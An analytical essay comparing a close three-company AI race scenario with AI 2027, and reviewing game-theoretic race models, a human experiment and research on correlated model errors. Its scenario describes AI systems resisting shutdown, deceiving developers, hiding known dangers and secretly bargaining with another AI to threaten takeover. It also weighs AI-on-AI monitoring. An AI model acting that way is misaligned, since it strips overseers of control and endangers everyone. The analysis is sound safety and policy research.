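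At the start of 2028 the treaty's signatories shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, because inspectors have no better way yet to confirm that nobody is training new models. By the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban. Humans survive and grow rich under a US-led world government, but they have permanently lost three quarters of space.

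### The three effects of a close race

Veld concludes from the exercise that a close race has three general effects. Companies become more reluctant to slow down, which Veld expects to raise the risk of catastrophe. They also release powerful models sooner, which Veld expects will probably lower the risk. Finally, the world ends up with a wider variety of powerful AI systems, and Veld is unsure how this affects the risk.

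First, a company that fears being overtaken has a reason to move computing power from alignment and control to making its models more capable. Veld gave this effect little weight, and it hardly changes the plot. Even with a comfortable lead in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses only 3% of its computing power for alignment, so competition can't reduce that share by much. In Veld's story, OpenBrain still uses 3% and both of its rivals use more. Someone who thinks a secure leader would use 20% should expect a close race to do much more damage than it does here.

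Veld's second effect comes from competition for customers and investors, which leads companies to sell models they might otherwise keep for their own research. People then see what AI can do, which increases both scrutiny of the companies and spending on safety. Veld thinks this makes it less likely that a small group seizes power or that humans lose control of AI. In the story, the public and the government take the leaked memo seriously because they have already seen job losses and the hospital deaths.

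Veld's story differs less from *AI 2027*, where a single company leads, than it first appears. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in *AI 2027* a month or two later than NeuroMorph releases Neuro-2 in Veld's story. The public is angry in *AI 2027* too, with 60% of Americans disapproving of OpenBrain. But unlike Veld's story, *AI 2027* has no fatal accident that investigators can trace to a model's deliberate choice. A closer race makes such an accident more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

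Governments can also prevent early release. In 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, according to *Government control of AI has begun* in the newsletter Transformer. Officials seem to have worried about the model's hacking abilities and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Anthropic had close competitors at the time, so commercial pressure alone doesn't ensure that the public sees the best models.

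The third effect is partly a matter of probability. Suppose each of n companies has the same chance p of producing an aligned system, independent of the results at the other companies. The chance that at least one system is aligned is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − p^n. The table compares one company with three for illustrative values of p.

| Each company's chance of success | At least one aligned system: one company | At least one aligned system: three companies | At least one misaligned system: one company | At least one misaligned system: three companies |
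|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 95% | over 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 70% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 78% |

Adding companies raises both the chance that at least one system is aligned and the chance that at least one is misaligned, so Veld is unsure about the overall effect. It depends on whether a single aligned system can protect everyone and whether a single misaligned system can ruin everything.

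The companies train their models in similar ways, so their results would not really be independent. If their results were perfectly correlated, three companies would be no more likely than one to produce an aligned system. The results differ in Veld's story because Elaris refuses for several months to use the opaque reasoning that OpenBrain and NeuroMorph adopt.

### Which events depend on near-equality?

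Companies that are six months behind also build different models, so variety alone doesn't require a close race. Near-equality matters because Elara-3 is good enough both to examine Agent-4 and to replace it. In *AI 2027*, weaker predecessors monitor Agent-4, and OpenBrain eventually loses its whole lead by shutting it down. Veld's President can shut Agent-4 down and still have a system almost as capable.

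Near-equality also reverses the government's merger plan. The emergency plan in *AI 2027* would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% by taking computing power from its rivals. In the newer story, officials take chips from OpenBrain and give them to a rival whose model looks safer. That choice would be much harder if the safer model were half a year behind OpenBrain's.

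All this helps only if Elara-3 really is aligned, which depends mostly on Veld's assumption that alignment is easier. In the table, when alignment is very hard, going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned system from 5% to 14%. If alignment is easier and each company has a 30% chance, the chance with three companies is 66%. Veld acknowledges being more optimistic about alignment than most of the AI Futures Project team, and says this is part of why Elaris succeeds. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the President might have handed most of OpenBrain's chips to another system that was deceiving its developers.

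Elaris succeeds, but the details are less encouraging. It has more computing power than its rivals, which helps it keep using a safer but less efficient way of reasoning. It still falls behind, and by August it has switched to neuralese to keep up. The race therefore pushes even the most careful company to abandon its precaution, and the switch turns out well only because NeuroMorph's research arrives in time. NeuroMorph devotes a larger share of its computing power to safety than Elaris does but never becomes confident in its own model.

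Other turning points rely on a capable government. The President orders the two systems to test each other, accepts an ambiguous result as enough reason to shut down the country's best model, and then picks the right company to receive its chips. Veld's Congress makes testing compulsory, a stronger step than the real US government had taken by mid-2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an executive order that set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models, although the government did this without a fatal accident to prompt it.

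Most of what happens from November onwards follows from Agent-4's resistance and its skill at persuasion. DeepCent exists in both stories, so Agent-4 could have found an ally there even if OpenBrain had been far ahead of its American rivals. If Agent-4 hadn't resisted, Veld's story would probably end much better for humans, because the United States would have an aligned system and most of the country's chips. If Agent-4 had resisted but OpenBrain had no close rival, officials would have faced Agent-4 without Elara-3's help. Veld made both changes at once, so comparing the two published stories can't show how much either one matters by itself.

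The endings are also surprisingly similar. Like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Veld's story finishes with a treaty, a secret bargain between AI systems, and humans keeping part of space. Veld first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it served many nations, but ran into problems with both. Veld borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and doesn't know whether the similarity reveals something about the world or only a lack of imagination. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the number of leading companies makes little difference to the outcome.

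Veld also chose the peaceful outcome, largely because it was easier to model. Veld thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have tried to take over and a world war would have followed. Veld found it hard to say which outcome was more likely.

### Would people react this way?

Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found its pattern of sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". Kokotajlo suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. Kokotajlo still takes the pattern seriously because similar things happen quite often in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. Those exercises give some indication of what informed players find believable, but they can't show how real leaders would behave. Kokotajlo also admitted that Agent-4 gives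 up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and was glad to see an alternative.

Several readers of the AI Futures Project's blog thought Veld had made people too sensible. One asked why anyone would care about four deaths in a hospital when terrorist attacks leave the news within days, and guessed that an AI accident would have to kill about 10,000 people to change politics as much as the story requires. The same reader cited two polls that ranked AI as the least important issue, and a survey in which only 28% knew that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. If the public did react, the reader expected it to demand an end to AI, or a pause, and to show little interest in alignment research.

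Veld replied that the public is alarmed by job losses and by seeing powerful models at work, as well as by the deaths. Veld still gave substantial probability to an inadequate or misguided government response. The objection is less convincing on the narrower point about numbers. The deaths in the story are unusual because they follow months of anger about unemployment and because investigators find that a commercial product knew about the danger and concealed it. But the story does depend on the public staying alarmed from early summer until October.

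Another reader wondered whether antitrust law would allow two of the leading companies to merge, which the story doesn't address. A different reader questioned the deal, pointing out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to reveal their hidden weapons to make their threat credible. Veld answered that the two plan to attack immediately if the talks fail, so they lose little by revealing them. A third thought the story neglected the fight over chips. In a longer draft, Veld had estimated that cyberattacks on data centres would slow AI progress by only about 10%, but this reader expected sabotage to slow it considerably more.

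One reader proposed replacing the fictional companies with real ones, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each behave differently in the lead. The plot supports this suggestion, because if OpenBrain had been the careful company and Elaris the reckless one, events that autumn would have gone very differently, even with the same one-month gaps.

The reader who doubted that the public would react also doubted that early release would teach people much. Most people use AI by typing questions into a browser, and the reader thought they wouldn't notice the difference between Agent-3 and Agent-4. Veld responded that the most drastic measures in the story come from the executive branch, and that the military and intelligence agencies tend to understand such issues before Congress and the public do. That makes the government's response more believable, but it weakens the case for the second effect,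 because officials who learn about AI from classified briefings could be just as well informed if OpenBrain had no close rivals and had released nothing.

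## Do closely matched developers race harder and spend less on safety?

A close race hardly reduces safety spending in Veld's scenario, but competition has a larger effect in most formal work on AI races. Precautions take time, so closely matched developers each have a reason to skip some of them. Governments can feel this pressure too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

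Racing harder and spending less on safety are separate effects. A company can speed up by moving chips from serving customers to research without changing its safety budget, or it can save time by testing less. Some models of AI races cover only one of these effects.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that appeared in a journal in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each team has a capability c between 0 and some maximum μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, explains capability as how quickly a firm could develop the technology, given its talent and money, if it took no precautions.

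Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

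Suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can be as careful as it likes until these two values are equal, which happens at

s = Δ / e.

A leader with no advantage therefore takes no precautions, and a leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity, e, takes every precaution. With full enmity, a lead of 0.25 gives a 75% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that to 50%, because the second team has less to gain from a reckless attempt to win.

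Extra teams make this worse because they shrink the average gap between the two most capable teams. The model draws capabilities at random, and with n teams that gap averages μ/(n + 1).

More teams also raise the danger when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams grows. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win, so its own safety cuts are less likely to cause a disaster.

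The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to a case with full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger rises when teams know where they stand in the race, because some of them learn that they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in the race, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Teams that don't know their position have no particular reason to be reckless.

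There are exceptions. Adding teams can lower the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. When enmity between teams is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

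Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that disclosures like the loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 could make two nearly level companies less careful in a hostile race. But teams in the model can't negotiate, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

In this model, a large lead makes the winner safe only because the leader understands the danger and wants to avoid it, so it has no reason to take any risk once it is sure to win. Closer competition would do little to reduce the caution of a company like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, which neglects safety even with a comfortable lead.

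### Why an extra developer can make the others speed up

Gan's model, whose capability curve showed what a month's lead is worth during a takeoff, covers whether developers race harder. Each of N developers chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5% and customers get the rest, so developers can't cut safety.

*Hazard* is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of every developer. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a basic business, and one also wins a prize representing commercial leadership.

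Let V be the net reduction in total hazard if every developer takes one month longer. The delay reduces hazard by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also adds a month of exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

If only one of N developers takes the extra month, total hazard falls by just V/N, because the others' systems are as dangerous as before. The delay costs that developer in two ways:

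- It receives its payoff a month later. At a monthly discount rate r, this costs r.
- It is less likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^k, so k measures how much the prize depends on speed. If all N developers are level, a month's delay costs k(N − 1)p/N, where p is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The developer accepts the delay only if V/N is at least as large as the sum of these costs. Multiplying by N gives

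V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

If the industry could delay all developers together, it would accept a one-month delay whenever V ≥ r, because it would count all of the hazard and the delay wouldn't change any developer's chance of winning the prize.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, k at 0.075 and p at one half for three developers. With these values, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. If the three are racing, each would accept a month's delay only if it cut total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, 33 times the cut the industry would require if it acted together.

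| Level developers | Cut in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a third developer makes the largest difference. A fourth can push the others only up to 95%, because the remaining 5% goes to safety research. Under a common rule, by comparison, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

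The row for three developers reflects the model's inputs. The 75%, like the 18 months, comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan chose k so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. Only the differences between that row and the others are results of the model.

Gan also recalculated the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, instead of 75%. Three developers still race through in 18 months, but a common rule would lower the probability from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 under the 75% input. The prize accounts for 44% of the difference between racing and a common rule, down from about 65% with the higher input, averaged over two ways of calculating it. The larger part now comes from each developer ignoring the hazard it imposes on the others.

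Those two forces reinforce each other. In the 75% case, developers would use only 0.33% of their computing power for capability research if they had no prize to compete for, and 3.1% if they competed for the prize but counted all the hazard from their own research. They use 50% only when both forces are present, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed.

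Developers would still hurry if the probability of catastrophe were lower. At 10%, a month's delay prevents so little hazard that developers would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize for winning, because they discount the future and ignore some of the hazard. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

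A faster takeoff would strengthen the incentive to race. With the same k, three developers use 33% of their computing power for research if the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, and the maximum of 95% if it lasts 12 months or less. Each month of a short takeoff is more dangerous, so hurrying through it avoids more risk.

### Does closeness matter, or only the number of rivals?

All of Gan's developers start level, so the table shows the effect of their number and not of the distance between them. The same formulas can be used to work out the effect of distance. With the calibrated prize, the advantage that a developer gains from one month of extra speed is proportional to

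3q(1 − q) / (1 + 3q),

where q is its chance of winning. This is largest at q = 1/3, which is exactly the case of three level developers. Now put one of them a year ahead. Its chance of winning rises to 55%, and the pull of the prize on it weakens by about 16%. For the two followers the pull weakens by about 6%. Closeness does strengthen the incentive to race, but not by much.

The answer changes if the prize goes almost entirely to whoever arrives first. With k at 0.5 instead of 0.075, a developer that is a year ahead is nearly certain to win, and its incentive to race falls by about 99%. It could then slow down for safety with almost no effect on its chance of winning. So how much near-equality matters depends on how much being first is worth. If customers can easily switch to a better model six months later, a company with a lead has nearly as much reason to hurry as one without.

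Gan's finding that extra developers make each one race harder also depends on an assumption about danger. The main version keeps the industry's total hazard at a given speed the same however many developers there are, so a newcomer reduces the share that each of the others takes into account. If every developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, a newcomer doesn't change the amount the others take into account, but it does make each of them less likely to win the prize. The cut in hazard needed to justify a month's delay is then about 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so beyond three, each developer has slightly less reason to race as more join. The total danger still rises with the number of developers in all of Gan's calculations, which go up to five, because more systems could cause a catastrophe.

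Newcomers also bring their own chips in this model, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

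This result is more directly about safety spending than Gan's. It also shows that above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects to lose on average from reaching AGI. In an account of the paper by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

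Below that critical number of firms, giving every firm more resources can make the race safer, since firms that expect to benefit from AGI want to survive to enjoy it. Above it, more resources increase the danger. A policy that limits computing power could therefore help in a crowded industry but do harm where there are only two or three companies.

### When a larger danger deters nobody

One might expect developers to stop once the possible catastrophe became bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, argues that they might not. It has two players who can each deploy AGI. Let V now be the value of AGI to its owner, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects

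πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other player expects −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is larger than I/π, but a player expects to gain from deploying only if V is larger than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because both players rush to deploy even though each expects to lose from it.

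For example, suppose I is 1, π is 80% and D is 20. A player will deploy to forestall its rival once V exceeds 1.25, even though deployment has a negative expected payoff until V reaches 6.25. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the 1.25 threshold doesn't change but the 6.25 threshold rises to 51.25, so the greater danger deters no one and widens the range of V in which players deploy recklessly.

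This gets worse when a player believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player in this example puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80% and its rival's at 75%. Preventing the rival's riskier deployment is then worth 0.05 × 20 = 1, which cancels the whole cost of deploying, so the player would go first for any positive V. Tan connects this with how AI executives justify their companies' speed, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that being at the frontier gives a company leverage over the industry's safety standards.

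The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival can deploy immediately. A player who waits in this model gains no safety, because the other player deploys at the same moment with the same chance of catastrophe. If the rival needed another year, waiting would allow a year of safety research, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan accepts this and expects a leader to put safety first if it can verify that its rival is far behind. The suicide region therefore depends on the developers being nearly level.

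Verification could also make the end of a race more dangerous, because a follower that learns its rival is about to deploy might release an unsafe system of its own. Tan calls this a "breakout". Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing a rival's position can increase risk-taking, although in their model the leader's precautions change, not the follower's.

In other models, fear can do more to restrain developers. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players can settle on mutual restraint before a race starts, if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. According to Gan's summary, Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms will not race forever if the risk is high enough. Which result applies depends largely on whether one side's restraint can still change what the other does.

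In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does. They object that racing increases several catastrophic risks for the winner too, and that the winner may not end up dominating the loser. If these problems reduced the payoff from racing alone from 4 to below 3, neither side would want to race against a rival that was holding back. They also argue that racing provokes the other side to race. They focus more on states than companies, but the reasoning applies to both, as long as each side can see that the other is holding back.

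### Does falling behind make people reckless?

These models make assumptions about how people respond to incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them to play the heads of rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

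In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also brought a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

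Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would choose safe development more often at 90% than at 60%, but found essentially no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. How much risk people took in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played.

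The strongest predictor of unsafe development was the opponent's last move. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs. A second analysis allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play. Among players who had just played safe, it found that the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

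The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe development, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. Players who had just made an unsafe choice played slightly less safely when they were ahead. Averaged over all situations, players also played slightly less safely when ahead, but that estimate was not significant either. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

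The experiment therefore supports imitation as an explanation better than fear of falling behind. It can't show whether being level makes people reckless, because every pair started level under the same rules and no group played against a distant rival. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas in most models of AI races a catastrophe hurts everyone.

If developers mainly imitate one another, they can end up developing safely or unsafely. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled players who either always make the same choice or copy their opponent's last move. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only stable strategy was to start safely and then copy. At the lower risks, it was stable either to develop unsafely every time or to start unsafely and then copy. Closely matched companies that watch one another could get stuck in a safe or an unsafe pattern, and their first moves would matter a great deal.

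### What customers, courts and insurers can reward

Competition can also make a company more careful. Customers who find that a model deletes files or leaks data can switch suppliers more easily if a rival's model is just as capable. Elaris and NeuroMorph both respond to this pressure in Veld's scenario. Gan's model leaves it out, because the developers' payoffs don't include revenue from customers.

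Courts add to this pressure by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Insurers can add more by auditing a company, basing its premiums on its risk, or refusing to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes companies safer overall, given that being insured also gives them less reason to be careful. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which did not fund the research.

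Trout finds that insurers have less to add for small risks and for accidents involving a company's own product, because customers and courts already punish carelessness there. These incentives weaken for catastrophes that harm people outside the market. A company can't lose more than it owns, so one worth $1 trillion would lose no more by causing $10 trillion of damage than by causing $1 trillion. A disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation, including that of careful companies, so part of the benefit of each company's caution goes to its competitors.

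Insurers could make the largest difference to these catastrophic risks, but Trout doesn't expect them to do so on their own. Some insurers have underpriced risks to win market share, so competition can weaken their discipline too. Trout proposes that governments require the leading developers to buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised insurer that they jointly own.

Tan suggests making a developer deposit money before it deploys AGI, because no insurer could pay out after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The developer would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit twice as large as one player's loss from the catastrophe, which no company or state could afford. A smaller deposit would narrow the region and could work better for disasters that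 people survive.

Sharing the prize would also reduce the pressure to race. In the example with I = 1, π = 80% and D = 20, Tan's formula implies that the players would wait as long as is best for both together only if the loser received at least about 44% of AGI's value. With an equal split, neither would gain by going first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a related idea, in which firms promise in advance to share extreme profits. Closely matched companies might accept such a promise more readily than a clear leader would, since each has a real chance of losing.

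### What the companies have done

Companies and officials already use the race as an argument against restrictions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has opposed some rules, including those on training AI with copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that the Trump administration has also cited the risk of losing ground to competitors. These statements show that the argument is politically useful, but a company that disliked a rule for other reasons might say the same thing.

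Events at OpenAI fit the theory that competition takes resources from safety, although disagreements inside the company could also explain them. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than humans. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that OpenAI never kept its promise to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023. Tan cites reports that safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 thought the company was putting commercial deadlines ahead of safety.

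In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. By March, its lead on Arena was so narrow that it could have lost first place within weeks if it had paused. That November, a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" included the decision among its complaints (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

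A company in that position has little reason to commit to restraint. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone, and that developer alone bears the competitive disadvantage. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about such commitments. According to UChicago Harris's explanation of their result, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach can lead its competitors to slow down too, so a firm that gives up a credible commitment could lose more than it gains by avoiding the delay.

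Anthropic, a developer known for its concern about AI risk, stopped promising to slow down alone at a time when several rivals were close. It could still choose to pause, and dropping the commitments is not evidence that it spent less on safety. Comparing one company's safety spending before and after its rivals caught up would be a much better test of whether near-equality was the cause.

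## Would AI systems from different developers restrain each other or join forces?

Suppose each developer's best system has a 30% chance of being misaligned. If three developers' results are independent, the chance of at least one misaligned system is 66%, and the chance of at least one aligned system is 97%. If the results are fully correlated, so that the three systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, those chances are 30% and 70%, the same as for a single developer.

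Whether three developers are safer than one depends on the mixed cases, in which some systems are aligned and others are not. With independent failures, a mixed case has a probability of 63%, and all three systems are misaligned only 2.7% of the time. If one misaligned system is enough for disaster, the risk is 66%. If one aligned system is enough to protect everyone, it is 2.7%. Between these extremes, let g be the chance that the aligned side prevails in a mixed case. The risk of disaster is then

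0.027 + 0.63 × (1 − g).

With three developers, the risk of takeover is lower than a single developer's 30% only if g, the chance that the aligned side prevails, is above about 57%. More generally, if each system has a chance m of being misaligned, three developers are safer than one when g is above (2 − m)/3. At m = 90%, the aligned side needs to prevail only 37% of the time, because a single developer would very likely fail. At m = 5%, it needs to prevail 65% of the time. People who are pessimistic about alignment therefore have more reason to want several developers, as long as the failures aren't all shared.

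In the middle column below, a common cause gives all three systems the same result half the time, and their results are otherwise independent.

| Outcome with three developers | Independent failures | Half correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one misaligned system | 66% | 48% | 30% |
| At least one aligned system | 97% | 84% | 70% |
| All three misaligned | 3% | 16% | 30% |

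Correlation does not change the 57% threshold. It brings the risk with three developers closer to the risk with one. This lowers the risk if misaligned systems usually win when only some systems are aligned, and raises it if aligned systems usually win.

### How alike would the failures be?

Leading developers use similar training methods and much of the same text, and some train models on the outputs of other developers' models. Staff moves, publications and distillation help followers keep up with a leader, but they also make the developers' systems more alike. A developer that catches up by stealing model weights gets the leader's system, including whatever goals it has. When developers are nearly level because of copying, their systems' failures are therefore likely to be correlated.

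Misalignment is hard to measure, but researchers can measure whether models make the same ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

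The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when they came from different companies. In the set of 71, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5.5 percentage points more of its errors with others. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. In the larger set of open models, sharing a developer mattered more than accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

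Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers judging independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected with five or six independent employers. Some of this overlap is harmless, because good judges should agree about weak candidates, but twenty models can still provide far fewer than twenty independent judgments.

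These are errors of knowledge and judgement, and goals might follow a different pattern. A training method that rewards the appearance of honesty could fail at every company yet give each system different aims. The systems would then all be misaligned but still rivals.

### Could one company's system check another's?

A system from a nearly level rival is capable enough to understand the work it is checking, unlike the weaker predecessors that monitor Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. It also has no hidden loyalty, from shared training, to the system it is examining. People could also have two such systems argue opposite sides of a question. If the two agreed, that would be stronger evidence than agreement between copies of one model, because they would be less likely to be colluding.

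In commentary on the three-company scenario published by the AI Futures Project, Veld describes two advantages for an aligned system in such a contest. First, it can tell the truth. A deceptive system has to keep its story consistent with every log, experiment and later statement that an examiner might compare, while an honest one only has to report what happened. Second, it can get human support. People control chips, buildings and legal authority, and once they know which system to trust, they can give it more computing power. Their help could decide a conflict between two evenly matched systems even if people alone could defeat neither, but it would matter much less if the misaligned system were far ahead.

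Honesty may also help a developer keep its later systems aligned. Veld argues that developers can notice when an honest system's goals begin to drift and correct the problem before it reaches the next model. Veld considers this safeguard brittle, because other goals that emerge in training can outweigh honesty.

Even a misaligned system might expose another one. If a rival with different goals took control, the misaligned system would lose everything along with humans, so it has a reason to warn people about whichever system is closest to winning. It could do this without caring about humans, but it would stop once it preferred a deal with the rival.

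Shared errors weaken the case for having AI systems check each other. Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A nearly level rival's model isn't too weak to act as an examiner, but it may make many of the same mistakes as the model it examines. People must also be able to tell which system is right when the two accuse each other, which the officials in the scenario find hard.

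### What favours the misaligned side?

Veld describes two advantages that misaligned systems have of their own. They can exploit any field where attack is easier than defence, whereas developers train aligned systems to avoid causing harm. They can also act without permission. An aligned system that asks before an important step will lose time, and it will refuse some steps because they are illegal.

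In hacking, attackers can have an advantage, but it might not last. Suppose a program has twenty flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The defender has only a 5% chance of having fixed the flaw that the attacker found. If the defender finds eighteen, the chance rises to 90%. An aligned system with enough computing power to find almost every flaw might therefore protect software well, but it might still have no comparable defence against a biological weapon.

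The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether the first powerful, power-seeking systems would leave one survivor or several the *polarity problem*. They tentatively think several would be safer. In their example, each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, so a single survivor would give humanity a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be aligned and could defend human interests or join coalitions. They acknowledge that humans could also become casualties of long wars between the systems. The example also assumes that whether one system is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If failures were fully correlated, there would be a 90% chance that the large population contained no aligned systems.

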